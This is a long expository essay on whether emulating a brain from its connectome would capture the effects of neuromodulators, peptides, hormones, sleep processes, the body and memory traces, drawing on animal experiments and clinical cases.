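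These effects involve several changes to the circuit. The review *Dopamine* lists at least four ion currents that dopamine alters in the pyloric circuit, as well as the strength of synapses and the place on the axon where spikes begin. In models, a switch in rhythm can also have more than one cause. *Activity-dependent neuromodulation and calcium homeostasis cooperate* uses a minimal version of the circuit, in which a fast pair of neurons and a slow pair both connect to a fifth neuron. In a model of this kind, the fifth neuron can switch from the slow rhythm to the fast one because of weaker electrical connections to it, weaker inhibitory synapses onto it, or weaker synapses within each pair.

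Eve Marder, who has studied the ganglion since the 1970s, concludes in *Neuromodulation of neuronal circuits* (2012) that the connectome provides a "minimal structure" and that modulators determine which circuit operates. Cornelia Bargmann, who studies worms, argues similarly in *Beyond the connectome* (2012) that each wiring map encodes several circuits, only some of which are active at any time.

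A dish without modulators is unnatural, though. According to *Convergent Comodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Circuit Output*, many of the neurons that supply the crab's ganglion are active at any given time. The study also found that a mixture of modulators at moderate concentrations made the rhythms of different crabs more alike. An emulation without modulators might therefore expose differences between individuals that modulators normally hide, and so behave more oddly than errors in its wiring would suggest.

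### Signals outside the worm's wiring

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how far the worm's wiring predicts the spread of activity, in the recordings that Shiu and colleagues cited as a warning about the worm. The team engineered worms in which a pulse of light could activate a single neuron while a microscope recorded calcium, a sign of activity, in the others. They held 113 worms still and stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds for up to 40 minutes. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66 percent of all possible pairs in the head. By a strict statistical test, 1,310 of the measured pairs, about 6 percent, were functionally connected, meaning that stimulating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other.

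They then repeated the stimulations in a model based on the connectome. Pairs of neurons with a strong predicted response tended to have a larger measured one, but across all pairs the model did worse than guessing the average response every time. Many neurons joined by a synapse didn't respond to one another, while some with almost no wired path between them responded strongly. The match improved when the team adjusted the strength and sign of every connection to fit the data, but it was still poor.

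To find out how much of the mismatch came from signals outside the synapses, the team repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that can't release the contents of dense-core vesicles normally. In normal worms, stimulating RID, a neuron with few and weak synapses, strongly activated three types of neuron that were expected from the wiring to stay quiet. In the mutants, those responses shrank or vanished. The team also found 53 pairs of neurons that were functionally connected in normal worms but not in mutants, and signals between them travelled about as fast as the rest. Peptides can therefore carry messages within seconds as well as change a neuron's settings.

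The 53 pairs are only 4 percent of the 1,310, but Randi and colleagues regard them as a minimum because the test misses pairs that communicate through both synapses and peptides. The wiring predicts the mutants only somewhat better than normal worms, so much of the mismatch must come from something other than peptides, such as wrong signs or strengths, or mistaken assumptions about how the neurons respond. The animals also carried so many added genes that, when free to move, they crawled at less than a fifth of the usual speed.

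Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023), in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, mapped where peptide signals could travel. They started with an earlier laboratory screen of more than 55,000 combinations of peptide and receptor, and kept those in which a low concentration of the peptide activated the receptor. This left 92 pairs of genes, one for the peptide and one for its receptor. They used records of gene activity to identify which neurons make each peptide and which make its receptor. They then drew a link from one neuron to another if the first makes the peptide, the second makes the receptor, and both have fibres in the same nerve bundle.

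The resulting peptide network contains 34 percent of all possible links between neurons, compared with 2.5 percent for synapses. If peptides can travel anywhere within the same region of the body, the figure rises to 44 percent. In the stricter 34 percent map, only about 5 percent of the pairs linked by peptides also have a chemical synapse. One pair of neuron types is linked by 18 different combinations of peptide and receptor. Another type, CAN, has no chemical synapses but many incoming and outgoing peptide links, so it would be isolated in a model without peptides or electrical synapses.

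These links are only possible ones, because an active gene doesn't prove that a neuron releases the peptide or that enough of it reaches the receptor. The 34 percent figure is also compatible with the 6 percent that Randi and colleagues measured, because a peptide can make a neuron more excitable without activating it, which their test wouldn't detect. Neither percentage should be applied to a human brain. A peptide can cross much of a worm's head by diffusion, but Randi and colleagues point out that the larger brains of mammals may limit how fast and how far such signals spread.

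### The same stimulus in a different state

A fly larva that feels a puff of air may hunch, which protects it, or swing its head from side to side, which can lead to escape. In *Feeding state-dependent neuropeptidergic modulation of reciprocally interconnected inhibitory neurons biases sensorimotor decisions* (2025), de Tredern, Manceau and colleagues tested whether the choice depends on what the larva has eaten. After 90 minutes on sugar alone, larvae hunched less often and swung their heads more than normally fed larvae. Starved larvae also swung their heads more.

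The neurons that detect the puff responded about equally in all groups. When the team skipped the puff and activated those neurons with light, the difference in behaviour remained, so the change had to lie deeper in the circuit. They traced it to two neurons that inhibit each other. In sugar-fed larvae, the neuron that promotes hunching was less active and the one that prevents it was more active. Two peptides related to neuropeptide Y, which helps regulate feeding in vertebrates, carry the information about diet. The wiring is unlikely to have changed, since starved larvae went back to crawling normally after 15 minutes of feeding.

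A simplified version with two neurons shows what each kind of omission would do. Suppose a puff gives the hunch neuron 10 units of input and the head-swing neuron 9, and each neuron subtracts twice its firing rate from the other's input. Starting from rest, the neuron with the stronger input silences the other, so the larva hunches. Suppose also that a peptide present only in hungry larvae changes the inputs to 9 and 10, so a hungry larva swings its head.

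| | When fed | When hungry |
|---|---|---|
| Living larva | Hunches | Swings its head |
| Model without the peptide | Hunches | Hunches |
| Model frozen at the hungry level | Swings its head | Swings its head |
| Model with an averaged level | Either, at random | Either, at random |

In the averaged model, both inputs are 9.5, so noise determines the response. Real larvae are less predictable, since hunger only shifts the odds. The averaged model's error would be the hardest to detect. If a modeller compared it with a group of larvae, half of them hungry, the model would hunch just as often as the group does, even though it would not respond to hunger.

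### Glia that count failures

Modulators also act on glia, which most brain models leave out. Mu, Bennett and colleagues (2019) studied this in young zebrafish. They held each fish still, recorded the swimming signals its brain sent to its tail, and moved a projected scene as if the fish were swimming. When they stopped the scene from responding, the fish tried harder for a while, then gave up and stayed passive before trying again.

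When a fish's swimming had no effect, neurons that release noradrenaline fired. Each time, calcium rose in glial cells called radial astrocytes, and built up over repeated failures. Once it was high enough, the glia activated neurons that suppress swimming. Disabling these glia made fish less likely to give up, and activating them artificially made fish stop swimming even though nothing was wrong.

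The glia in effect count failed attempts over many seconds. In a point neuron with a time constant of 20 milliseconds, the effect of an input decays about a thousand times faster. A network of such neurons could still keep a count if activity circulated in a loop, but a fish whose glia already keep the count would not need that loop in its connectome. A neuron-only emulation of the fish would therefore probably keep struggling.

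### Brains without dopamine or orexin

Zhou and Palmiter (1995) engineered mice whose dopamine neurons couldn't make dopamine. The neurons and their long fibres looked normal, so the mice had something close to a brain with intact wiring and one missing modulator. Within a few weeks of birth they hardly moved and stopped eating, and without treatment they died. Minutes after an injection of L-DOPA, which the brain converts into dopamine, they became active and ate more than ordinary mice, which showed that the circuits for walking and eating were already there.

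In 1982, several drug users in California injected a home-made opioid that contained a by-product called MPTP, and soon afterwards could barely move or speak. Langston and colleagues (1983) identified MPTP as the cause. It kills dopamine neurons in the midbrain and produces the symptoms of severe Parkinson's disease. The patients remained conscious, and L-DOPA helped them to move. This evidence is less exact than the evidence from mice, because MPTP destroyed cells and so changed the wiring as well, but it shows a similar effect in humans.

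A human emulation without dopamine would probably start very few actions, including speech. Its builders might conclude that the scan had failed, even if most of the person's memories were intact. If the emulation instead treated dopamine as a fast excitatory transmitter, as Shiu's fly model does, its dopamine neurons would excite every neuron they connect to, including those that dopamine normally inhibits.

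Orexin is a neuropeptide released by roughly 70,000 neurons in the human hypothalamus. People who have narcolepsy with cataplexy have usually lost most of these neurons. They sleep about as much over a full day as other people, but they keep falling asleep during the day and waking at night. Laughter or surprise can also trigger cataplexy, in which their muscles suddenly go limp while they are fully conscious. Mice without the orexin gene have similar attacks even though they still have the neurons, so losing the peptide is enough to cause them.

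An emulation without orexin could therefore pass a short test but fall asleep during a longer one. Fewer than one in a million of the brain's neurons produce orexin, so a model could lack all of them and still easily meet either of the neuron-count rules described earlier.

In these cases, the animal loses one modulator but keeps the rest and has time to adapt. An animal that lost all of them would not survive to be studied. The crab's gastric mill circuit suggests that some functions would disappear altogether, because its rhythm needs modulators to start.

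### Fixed in one moment

Freezing a modulator causes a different fault. With dopamine, noradrenaline and the other modulators fixed at normal levels, the emulation moves, talks and reacts like the original person, but it can't leave the state that person was in at one particular moment. If the person was calm and alert, the emulation might hold an excellent five-minute conversation. If it were told that its house was on fire, it would understand the words through its fast synapses, but no surge of noradrenaline would sharpen its attention. It would be no sleepier after 20 hours awake, no more cheerful in the hours after good news, and no less persistent after repeated failure.

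To detect the fault, an observer would have to follow the emulation for hours, or change its circumstances and see whether its state changes too. Comparing the emulation with the person at the same moment wouldn't reveal the fault, whereas a brain without dopamine looks wrong immediately.

Builders also can't easily choose which chemical state to fix in the model, because the scan doesn't record modulator levels. They would set thresholds and synaptic strengths from recordings of other brains, each with its own chemistry. The values for one cell type might come from a sleepy mouse, and those for a neighbouring type from tissue slices. The model would then be fixed in a combination of states that no brain was ever in, which may be worse than fixing it in a real one.

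### Whether a few global variables would be enough

People who want to run an emulation early could reasonably propose adding one brain-wide level for each of the main modulators, perhaps five or ten in all, and letting these levels shift thresholds and synaptic strengths everywhere. This would take almost no extra computing. Anatomy partly supports this approach, because small groups of cells send dopamine, serotonin and noradrenaline to large parts of the brain. Bentley, Branicky and colleagues (2016), in *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans*, found a similar pattern in the worm, where the network for dopamine and related modulators is star-shaped, with a few hubs that broadcast to many cells.

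Medicine provides even better support. L-DOPA spreads through the whole body when swallowed, yet it helps patients with Parkinson's disease walk better. Dauvilliers and colleagues (2025) gave people with narcolepsy oveporexton pills, which activate one of the two orexin receptors wherever that receptor is found. In tests, these patients stayed awake much longer than those who took a placebo. Both drugs restore a lot of function without being targeted at particular parts of the brain, so a crude variable in an emulation might do the same.

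Receptors are the main difficulty in emulating neuromodulators, because the same modulator can affect different neurons in opposite ways. The Picower Institute at MIT describes it as a paradox that modulators reach millions of cells and yet have precise effects. In the striatum, a region involved in movement, dopamine makes neurons with D1 receptors more excitable and neurons with D2 receptors less excitable. A global variable that pushed both the same way would be wrong for one of them. *Dopaminergic and Cholinergic Modulation of Large Scale Networks in silico Using Snudda* added dopamine to a detailed model of the striatum, which required fitting its effects to experimental data for each cell type. The review *The Neuromodulatory Role of the Noradrenergic and Cholinergic Systems and Their Interplay* concludes that uneven receptors make the effects of noradrenaline and acetylcholine hard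 to generalize, because those effects depend so much on the region.

A better version of the reply would combine a few global levels with many local sensitivities. The threshold of neuron i would then be

θᵢ = θ₀ᵢ − (aᵢ₁ · m₁ + aᵢ₂ · m₂ + …)

where m₁, m₂ and so on are the brain-wide levels. If neurons of one type share their sensitivities, a brain with 3,000 cell types and ten modulators needs 30,000 values of a. That is tiny compared with the number of synapses, and maps of gene activity could provide first guesses. The levels themselves are then the easy part, and most of the work lies in measuring the sensitivities.

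Local release is harder to fit into this scheme. In the worm, most of the 92 peptide networks that Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues mapped connect only limited groups of neurons, and just 23 have the broadcasting shape that suits a global variable. The drugs' side effects also show that a uniform level helps where the brain had too little but does harm where, or when, it needed less. After years on L-DOPA, many patients develop involuntary movements, and some who take drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors directly start to gamble compulsively. In the oveporexton trial, the most common side effect was insomnia.

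The model's own neurons must also control the level of each modulator. If operators set the levels by hand, the emulation's alertness won't rise at bad news or fall at night unless someone changes the settings. Modeling this control requires knowing which cells release each modulator and what makes them do so. With all this, global variables would probably recover broad states such as drowsiness and readiness to move. The evidence gives much less reason to expect them to recover behavior that depends on peptides acting within one small circuit, such as the larva's choice between hunching and swinging its head.

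### Models that add modulators to a connectome

Few models have added neuromodulators or neuropeptides to a measured connectome. *Ising dynamics on multilayer networks with heterogeneous layers* (2025) joins a map of the worm's synapses to a map of its peptides and other modulators, and treats each neuron as a switch that tends to copy its neighbours. Adding the modulator map let the synaptic network keep its coordinated activity at a higher level of random noise. The model is too abstract to predict any behaviour. De Tredern's team tested their explanation in a model of the larva's circuit, and found that shifting the activity of the two inhibitory neurons was enough to favour head swings. Their approach works well because they already knew which cells the peptides act on.

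The largest attempt so far is by Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. They built a network of 172,433 neurons from the brain and nerve cord of one female fly, kept the parameters of Shiu's model and placed the network in a simulated body. The simulated fly reached 95 percent of the odour sources in a set of arenas, compared with 18 percent when the connections were shuffled. The model includes dopamine only as a signal that weakens certain synapses during learning. *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* (2026) also concentrates on learning, and neither model uses dopamine to make the fly more alert or more eager to eat.

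Two of the tests by Minnick and colleagues are relevant to global variables, although the team ran them for other reasons. In the first, they gave every neuron the same low level of random input, a crude brain-wide setting. When the input arrived twice a second, a neuron that can make living flies either run or freeze began to affect the legs, which it had barely done without the input. But the same setting cut the feeding response to sugar from 1.9 spikes a second to 0.35, too little to pass the test.

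The second test concerned Kenyon cells, which encode odours. In a living fly, 5 to 10 percent of them respond to a given odour, but in the model 68 percent did. The team corrected this by reducing the output of one class of neurons in the smell pathway to 15 percent of its original strength, after which about 7 percent of the Kenyon cells typically responded. When they instead made all the local neurons in that region inhibitory, the figure fell to 1.4 percent, which was too low. This single adjustment to output strength made up for a great deal of missing biology, but the team could choose it only because other researchers had already counted how many Kenyon cells respond in real flies.

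## Hormones and signals from the body

The brain's own neurons release most of its neuromodulators, so a brain scan includes the cells that make them. Hormones are signalling molecules that travel in the blood, and most come from organs that a brain scan would leave out. Cortisol comes from the adrenal glands above the kidneys, thyroid hormone from the thyroid gland in the neck, and leptin from fat. People who lose one of these hormones usually keep their memories and most of their abilities, but their mood, energy or appetites can change greatly.

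### Cortisol's route from the brain and back

Cortisol helps the body prepare for the day and respond to stress. Lightman, Birnie and Conway-Campbell (2020), in *Dynamics of ACTH and Cortisol Secretion and Implications for Disease*, describe the loop that controls it:

1. Neurons in the hypothalamus release a hormone called CRH into small blood vessels that lead to the pituitary gland, just below the brain.
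2. CRH makes the pituitary release a second hormone, ACTH, into the general circulation.
3. ACTH makes the adrenal glands produce cortisol from cholesterol. They can't store cortisol, so its release lags slightly behind the ACTH.
4. The blood carries cortisol around the body and into the brain.
5. Cortisol suppresses the release of CRH and ACTH, which brings its own level down again.

Because of the delays in this loop, cortisol comes in pulses, roughly one an hour. The brain doesn't generate them. Rats' pituitary and adrenal glands still produced pulses when experimenters infused CRH steadily, and in sheep the pulses continued after surgeons disconnected the hypothalamus from the pituitary. The brain's daily clock controls the height of the pulses, which in humans peaks around waking and is lowest early in the night.

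In brain cells, cortisol binds to two kinds of receptor, MR and GR. The receptors then move to the cell's nucleus, attach to DNA and switch particular genes on or off, which changes the proteins the cell makes. *The stressed brain of humans and rodents* (Joëls, Karst and Sarabdjitsingh, 2018) reports that most known effects on neurons appear after about an hour. Cortisol can also act within minutes, without involving genes, by changing how much transmitter a synapse releases.

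The mineralocorticoid receptor (MR) binds cortisol about ten times as tightly as the glucocorticoid receptor (GR) does. The share of receptors occupied is C / (C + K), where C is the concentration of free cortisol and K is the concentration at which half the receptors are occupied. Plausible round numbers for K are 0.5 nanomolar for MR and 5 for GR. At a resting level of 1 nanomolar, cortisol occupies 67 percent of MR but only 17 percent of GR. At 20 nanomolar, during a large pulse, it occupies 98 percent and 80 percent. If the level spends equal time at 1 and 20, GR occupancy averages 48 percent. A model that held cortisol at the average level, 10.5 nanomolar, would keep GR occupancy at 68 percent, which is too high on average and omits the drop to 17 percent between pulses.

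### What a scan of the brain alone would miss

| Part of the loop | In a scan of the brain |
|---|---|
| CRH neurons and the clock that influences them | Present, but without their chemistry |
| Pituitary gland | Missing unless technicians remove it with the brain |
| Adrenal glands and the nerve that adjusts their sensitivity | Missing |
| Proteins that carry cortisol in the blood, and the liver, which breaks it down | Missing |
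| Receptors in brain cells and the genes they control | Not visible in the wiring |

A detailed emulation that lacked cortisol might behave worse than a cruder one. The review *The Hypothalamic-Pituitary-Adrenal Axis* reports that removing an animal's adrenal glands makes neurons in the hypothalamus produce and release more of their signalling peptides, because adrenal hormones no longer suppress them. Unlike a cruder emulation with fixed chemistry, one that modelled this response but received no cortisol would drift into the state of an animal without adrenal glands.

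### How people think and behave without enough cortisol

Changes in cortisol have small effects over a few hours. In *Time-dependent effects of cortisol on selective attention and emotional interference* (Henckens, van Wingen and colleagues, 2012), 65 young men took either a placebo or 10 milligrams of hydrocortisone (cortisol in pill form) and named the colours of neutral and upsetting words. Men who had taken hydrocortisone an hour earlier were 1.3 percentage points less accurate on the upsetting words than on the neutral ones. The placebo group and men who had taken hydrocortisone four and a half hours earlier were slightly more accurate on the upsetting words. The difference between the three groups fell short of statistical significance. Joëls and colleagues cite many other studies in which people were more emotional and focused on the present just after a cortisol peak, and had better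 self-control more than an hour later. However, in *Effects of stress-related neuromodulators on amygdala and hippocampus resting state functional connectivity*, hydrocortisone did not change the links between activity in two brain regions that respond to stress and activity elsewhere in the brain.

The pattern of cortisol over the day matters as well as the amount. In *Glucocorticoid ultradian rhythmicity differentially regulates mood and resting state networks* (2021), Kalafatakis, Russell and colleagues used a drug to block cortisol production in 15 healthy men, then replaced it with 20 milligrams of hydrocortisone a day. They gave it in three ways, for five days each: pills, a pump that followed a smooth daily curve, and a pump that delivered a pulse every three hours. The pattern affected how vigorous, tired and focused the men felt in the morning. Lightman and colleagues report that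 the men did well on a hard memory task only when they received pulses, though the pattern made no difference to an easier version.

Patients whose bodies can't make enough cortisol have adrenal insufficiency, which can kill them if untreated. Experimenters therefore can't withhold the hormone for long to see how thought changes, but doctors sometimes see untreated patients who are depressed, delirious or deluded. *Severe Psychotic Disorder as the Main Manifestation of Adrenal Insufficiency* describes a patient whose psychosis had resisted antipsychotic drugs but ended after three days of hydrocortisone. Small case series from the 1940s and 1950s found psychiatric disorders in 64 to 85 percent of patients. But adrenal failure can also disturb salt and sugar levels in the blood, which would affect the brain even if it had no cortisol receptors. An emulation has no blood, so it might escape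 some of these symptoms.

Patients treated for cortisol deficiency do much better, though most pills reproduce the hormone's natural rhythm poorly. *Cognitive Assessment in Adults With Adrenal Cortisol Insufficiency* (Ben-Shlomo, Koh and colleagues, 2025) reviews five controlled studies with 224 patients in total. In one of them, 70 percent of 60 patients reported memory problems, compared with 26 percent of 30 healthy people. Objective tests across the five studies found only mild or inconsistent deficits. The study of 60 patients found no difference between those tested before their morning dose and those tested after it, so a short gap in cortisol seems to do little measurable harm. In a six-week trial, giving hydrocortisone in pulses improved the mood, fatigue and perceived sleep quality of 22 patients but not their scores on tests of emotional processing.

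### Hunger, thyroid and sex hormones

Fat cells release leptin in proportion to how much fat they store. The stomach releases ghrelin before meals, which increases hunger, and the pancreas releases insulin after meals, which helps reduce it. All three hormones act on neurons in the hypothalamus and elsewhere.

A few people inherit a faulty leptin gene and are extremely hungry from infancy. *When Leptin Is Not There* describes three adults from one family who began leptin treatment and lost 47.5, 60.0 and 76.2 kilograms in 18 months. The man finally went through puberty, and the women began to ovulate and have regular periods. The brain responds much sooner than the body. In *Long-Term Stabilization Effects of Leptin on Brain Functions in a Leptin-Deficient Patient*, a girl's hypothalamus and areas involved in reward responded differently to pictures of food three days after treatment began.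 Studies of leptin deficiency involve very few patients, but chance is an unlikely explanation because the effects are very large and treatment reliably reverses them.

These patients' brains developed without leptin, whereas an emulated adult's brain would have developed with it. Starvation, which lowers leptin, may be a closer comparison. In *The Biology of Human Starvation* (1950), Ancel Keys and colleagues reported on 36 healthy men who ate about half their usual food for 24 weeks. Many became irritable and thought constantly about food. An emulation with no leptin signal might do the same, even though it would not need food.

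Thyroid hormone acts mainly by changing gene activity, and its main form stays in the blood so long that levels take weeks to fall after the gland stops working. People then become slow, forgetful and low in mood. In *Myxoedematous Madness* (1949), the physician Richard Asher described 14 patients with severe thyroid deficiency and psychosis, most of whom recovered with thyroid extract. Mild deficiency has much smaller effects. In *Health Status, Mood, and Cognition in Experimentally Induced Subclinical Hypothyroidism* (2007), Samuels and colleagues slightly reduced the thyroid doses of 19 patients without telling them when, and found modest declines in mood and working memory. A baby without thyroid hormone can suffer lasting intellectual disability, but an emulation of an adult wouldn't, because the adult's brain has already developed.

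Finkelstein and colleagues (2013), in *Gonadal Steroids and Body Composition, Strength, and Sexual Function in Men*, suppressed the sex hormones of 198 healthy men and gave them various doses of testosterone, or none, for 16 weeks. The lower the dose, the more their sexual desire declined. In a second group of 202 men, they also blocked the conversion of testosterone into oestrogen and found that a lack of either hormone contributed to the decline. An emulation without sex hormones might therefore remember the original person's attachments but gradually feel less sexual desire.

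### Sleep pressure and the daily clock

Two processes inside the brain largely determine when people sleep, and a crude emulation could lack both. The first is sleep pressure, which builds up while a person is awake, partly because a chemical called adenosine accumulates between cells. Caffeine keeps people awake by blocking adenosine's receptors. In a model that Alexander Borbély proposed in 1982, sleep pressure S moves towards 1 during waking and towards 0 during sleep:

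awake: dS/dt = (1 − S) / 18 hours

asleep: dS/dt = −S / 4 hours

With rounded time constants, S rises from 0.08 on waking to 0.62 after 16 hours awake, and eight hours of sleep bring it back to 0.08. If the person stays awake for 40 hours instead, S reaches 0.90.

The second process is the daily clock, which is run by about 20,000 neurons in the hypothalamus. Each neuron keeps time with genes whose proteins build up over many hours and then switch the same genes off. An emulation that included all these neurons and the synapses between them, but didn't model the genes, would have no clock. Even with the genes, the clock would drift by some minutes a day unless the emulation also received a daylight signal, which normally comes from the eyes.

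### How soon each lack would show

If an emulation's neurons can respond to these signals, removing one would probably have effects on roughly the following timescales. The entries are extrapolations from patients and experiments, since nobody has tested an emulation.

| Missing signal | Within hours or days | Within weeks or months |
|---|---|---|
| Cortisol | Subtle changes in attention and in reactions to stress | Fatigue, low mood, sometimes delusions |
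| Leptin | Stronger responses to food | Preoccupation with food |
| Thyroid hormone | Little | Slowness, poor memory, low mood, rarely psychosis |
| Sex hormones | Little | Less sexual desire, mood changes in some people |
| Sleep pressure and clock | No tiredness at night | Unknown |

### Whether a mind needs a body

Some philosophers and scientists hold that thinking depends on having a body that senses and acts, a view called embodied cognition. If they are right, an emulation of the brain alone might not have a normal mind. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio argues more specifically that feelings are largely the brain's perception of changes in the body, and that these feelings steer decisions. Some of his patients with damage to the front of the brain could reason well but made disastrous choices. In a card game, they kept choosing decks that lost money in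 the long run, and unlike healthy players, they did not start to sweat before risky choices.

High spinal cord injuries test this idea because they cut off most sensation from below the neck. George Hohmann, a psychologist who had such an injury, interviewed 25 injured men for a 1966 study. Many, especially those with higher injuries, said their anger and fear had become weaker. Later studies found that people with these injuries still felt strong emotions. In *Decision Making in Patients with Spinal Cord Damage* (2001), North and O'Carroll gave the card game to people whose spinal cords were damaged at the neck, and they played as well as uninjured people.

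People with locked-in syndrome, usually caused by a brainstem stroke, remain conscious but can move little except their eyes. *A Survey on Self-Assessed Well-Being in a Cohort of Chronic Locked-In Syndrome Patients* (Bruno and colleagues, 2011) analysed answers from 65 patients, 47 of whom said they were happy. Unhappy patients may have been less likely to reply. Still, people with the syndrome can hold opinions, make jokes and write books, so a mature mind evidently doesn't need to move its body to keep its personality.

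Neither group has lost all signals from the body. The vagus nerve, which carries signals from the heart and gut, bypasses the spinal cord, and the blood still delivers hormones to the brain. Many locked-in patients can also feel touch and pain, so their condition is mainly a loss of movement. These cases are good evidence against the claim that personality depends on constant feedback from the limbs, but nobody has observed a person without a heartbeat, hormones or any signals from the gut.

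Builders of an emulation can accept Damasio's argument that a normal mind needs a body, because they can supply a substitute body. Damasio expects that a brain kept alive in a vat would not have a normal mind. He accepts that it might have some kind of mind if someone stimulated its nerves with realistic signals, but says that the experimenter would then have built a substitute body.

### Adding a simple model of the body

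A simple body model would calculate heartbeat, stomach fullness, the time of day and the levels of perhaps a dozen hormones, and feed them to the emulated brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect an embodied emulation to need hormone signals among its inputs, but leave open whether a model of the brain alone could be faithful. Researchers have already described the cortisol loop with a few equations. *Differentiation between genomic and non-genomic feedback controls yields an HPA axis model* includes both fast feedback, which takes seconds, and slow feedback through genes, which takes 15 minutes to two hours.

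If the body model also responds to the emulated brain's CRH neurons, bad news can raise cortisol, which later suppresses its own release. The model can also make hunger rise before meals and sleep pressure build up by evening. This may restore much of the effect of hormones that act mainly on a small, known group of neurons.

But a hormone level has no effect on a neuron that can't respond to it. *A Mutation in the Human Leptin Receptor Gene Causes Obesity and Pituitary Dysfunction* (Clément et al., 1998) describes three sisters who had plenty of leptin but no working receptors for it. They were severely obese and hadn't gone through puberty. More leptin wouldn't have helped them, but doctors can now give some patients with this condition setmelanotide, which activates a later step in the same pathway. In a 2020 trial, 5 of 11 patients lost at least a tenth of their weight in about a year.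 A builder could similarly leave out the leptin receptors and apply a hunger signal directly to the neurons that leptin would have influenced.

Cortisol is much harder to imitate in this way because it affects so many cells. The modulator equation from the previous section would need at least a fast term and a slow one:

θᵢ = θ₀ᵢ − (aᵢ · M + bᵢ · G)

dG/dt = (g − G) / τ

M is the share of MR occupied now, and g is the same share for GR. G follows g with a delay of an hour or more and stands in for the proteins that cortisol makes the cell produce. As with dopamine, the sensitivities aᵢ and bᵢ can differ in sign from neuron to neuron. Joëls and colleagues report that cortisol's rodent equivalent quickly reduces glutamate release in part of the hypothalamus but increases it in part of the hippocampus. In the amygdala, which is important for emotion, a second pulse more than an hour after the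 first can have the opposite effect, so even a fixed sensitivity for each neuron would be wrong there.

A map of receptors wouldn't determine the sensitivities either. One class of hippocampal neurons has plenty of GR, and cortisol changes their gene activity much as it does in neighbouring cells. Yet in unstressed animals, these changes have no apparent effect on how the neurons function. Joëls and colleagues conclude that scientists can't yet build a reliable model that predicts behaviour from cortisol's effects on individual cells.

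Sensitivity to hormones also varies between people. Schmidt and colleagues (1998), in *Differential Behavioral Effects of Gonadal Steroids in Women with and in Those without Premenstrual Syndrome*, used a drug to shut down the ovaries of women with severe premenstrual symptoms. Ten of them improved, and their symptoms returned when the researchers added oestrogen or progesterone. The same treatment had no effect on the mood of 15 women without the syndrome. An emulation of one of the ten, built with the average woman's sensitivities, would have a steadier temperament than she had, even if its hormone levels exactly matched hers.

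## Plasticity, new memories and neural growth

The effects of most hormones and modulators wear off, but experience can change a brain for life. Builders of an emulation would need to recover from a dead brain what the person had learned, and then make a model that can keep learning. They could succeed at only one of these, as in the earlier example of the emulation that remembers a woman's schooldays but can't learn.

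### What a static scan might preserve

Old memories don't seem to need continuous brain activity. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patients still have their long-term memories when they wake. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* describes worms that kept a learned behaviour after cryogenic storage, though one of its authors did that experiment and nobody has independently replicated it. Some lasting physical trace, which neuroscientists call an engram, must preserve a memory while activity is stopped.

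For *What are memories made of?* (2025), Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie asked neuroscientists what a memory trace consists of and whether anyone could recover it from a preserved brain. They received 312 responses, 33 from researchers who had published on engrams or related topics and 279 from people with abstracts at a computational neuroscience conference. About three quarters of respondents answered every required question.

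| Question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Would a well-preserved brain hold enough information to decode at least some long-term memories? | 41% |
| Could someone emulate an animal, memories included, from its brain structure and recordings of other animals of its species? | 40% |
| Could they do so with recordings from the same animal's brain cells? | 62% |
| When will there be even odds that someone has emulated a worm, a mouse and a human? | 2045, 2065 and 2125 |

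The median answer was 41 percent, but the answers cluster around 10 percent and 75 percent. Most respondents (70.5 percent) agreed that long-term memories lie mainly in the connections between neurons and the strengths of synapses, not in molecular details. Yet most also thought that reading memories would require measuring the types and locations of individual biomolecules in at least some cases. The preservation method in the questions keeps most of those molecules in place, but an ordinary electron-microscope scan doesn't show them, so 41 percent is probably too high for a connectome alone.

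Recordings from the same animal raised the median by 22 percentage points, so the respondents evidently saw borrowed values as a serious weakness. But these are the opinions of the 7 percent of conference authors and 12 percent of engram researchers who replied. The engram researchers were less optimistic about decoding memories (a median of 30 percent, against 50 percent), though this difference could be due to chance.

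### Synapses or the insides of cells

Poo and colleagues (2016), in *What is memory?*, describe an experiment in which researchers weakened synapses in the amygdala of animals that had learned to fear a cue, which reduced their fear response. Strengthening the synapses again restored it. This shows that synapses matter to recall, but not that they hold everything the animals had learned.

Ryan, Roy and colleagues (2015), in *Engram cells retain memory under retrograde amnesia*, tried to separate synapse strength from the pattern of connections. They labelled the hippocampal cells that were active while mice received a shock in a particular chamber, and made those cells respond to light. Right after the shock, they gave some mice anisomycin, a drug that blocks protein production. The next day, these mice froze much less in the chamber than untreated mice, a sign that they had forgotten the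 shock. Their labelled cells also lacked the stronger synapses and extra dendritic spines (small bumps that receive signals) that the team found in untreated mice.

But when the team activated the labelled cells with light, the forgetful mice froze as much as the others. Labelled cells in one part of the hippocampus were still unusually likely to connect to labelled cells in the next part. Ryan and colleagues proposed that the pattern of connections stores the memory, and that strong synapses are needed to retrieve it. If so, an emulation with the right connections but slightly wrong strengths might contain memories that no ordinary reminder could bring back.

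More recent experiments suggest that the drug dose explains part of this result. *Protein Synthesis Blockade Prevents Fear Memory Reactivation* (Hong et al., 2026) found the same light-triggered recall after one dose of anisomycin, but not after four doses over six hours. One dose left the number of synapses between labelled cells roughly normal but shrank their spines, while four doses reduced both synapse number and spine size. *Comprehensive protein synthesis inhibition impairs natural and artificial memory recall* (Kim, Hong and Kaang, 2026) reported that combining anisomycin with a second drug also abolished light-triggered recall, though the study had only seven to nine mice per group and didn't examine their synapses. Both results fit the idea that a memory needs particular connections, since the stronger treatment seems to prevent those connections from forming.

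Critics doubt that the forgetful mice had lost anything stored in their synapses. *Can Forgetting Be Due to Changes in Engram Cell Plasticity?* points to experiments in which animals recovered a memory after a reminder, or after a second dose of the same kind of drug just before the test. On this view, the drug changes the state in which the animal learned, and the animal remembers again when that state returns. If so, an emulation in the wrong chemical state could seem to have lost memories it still had.

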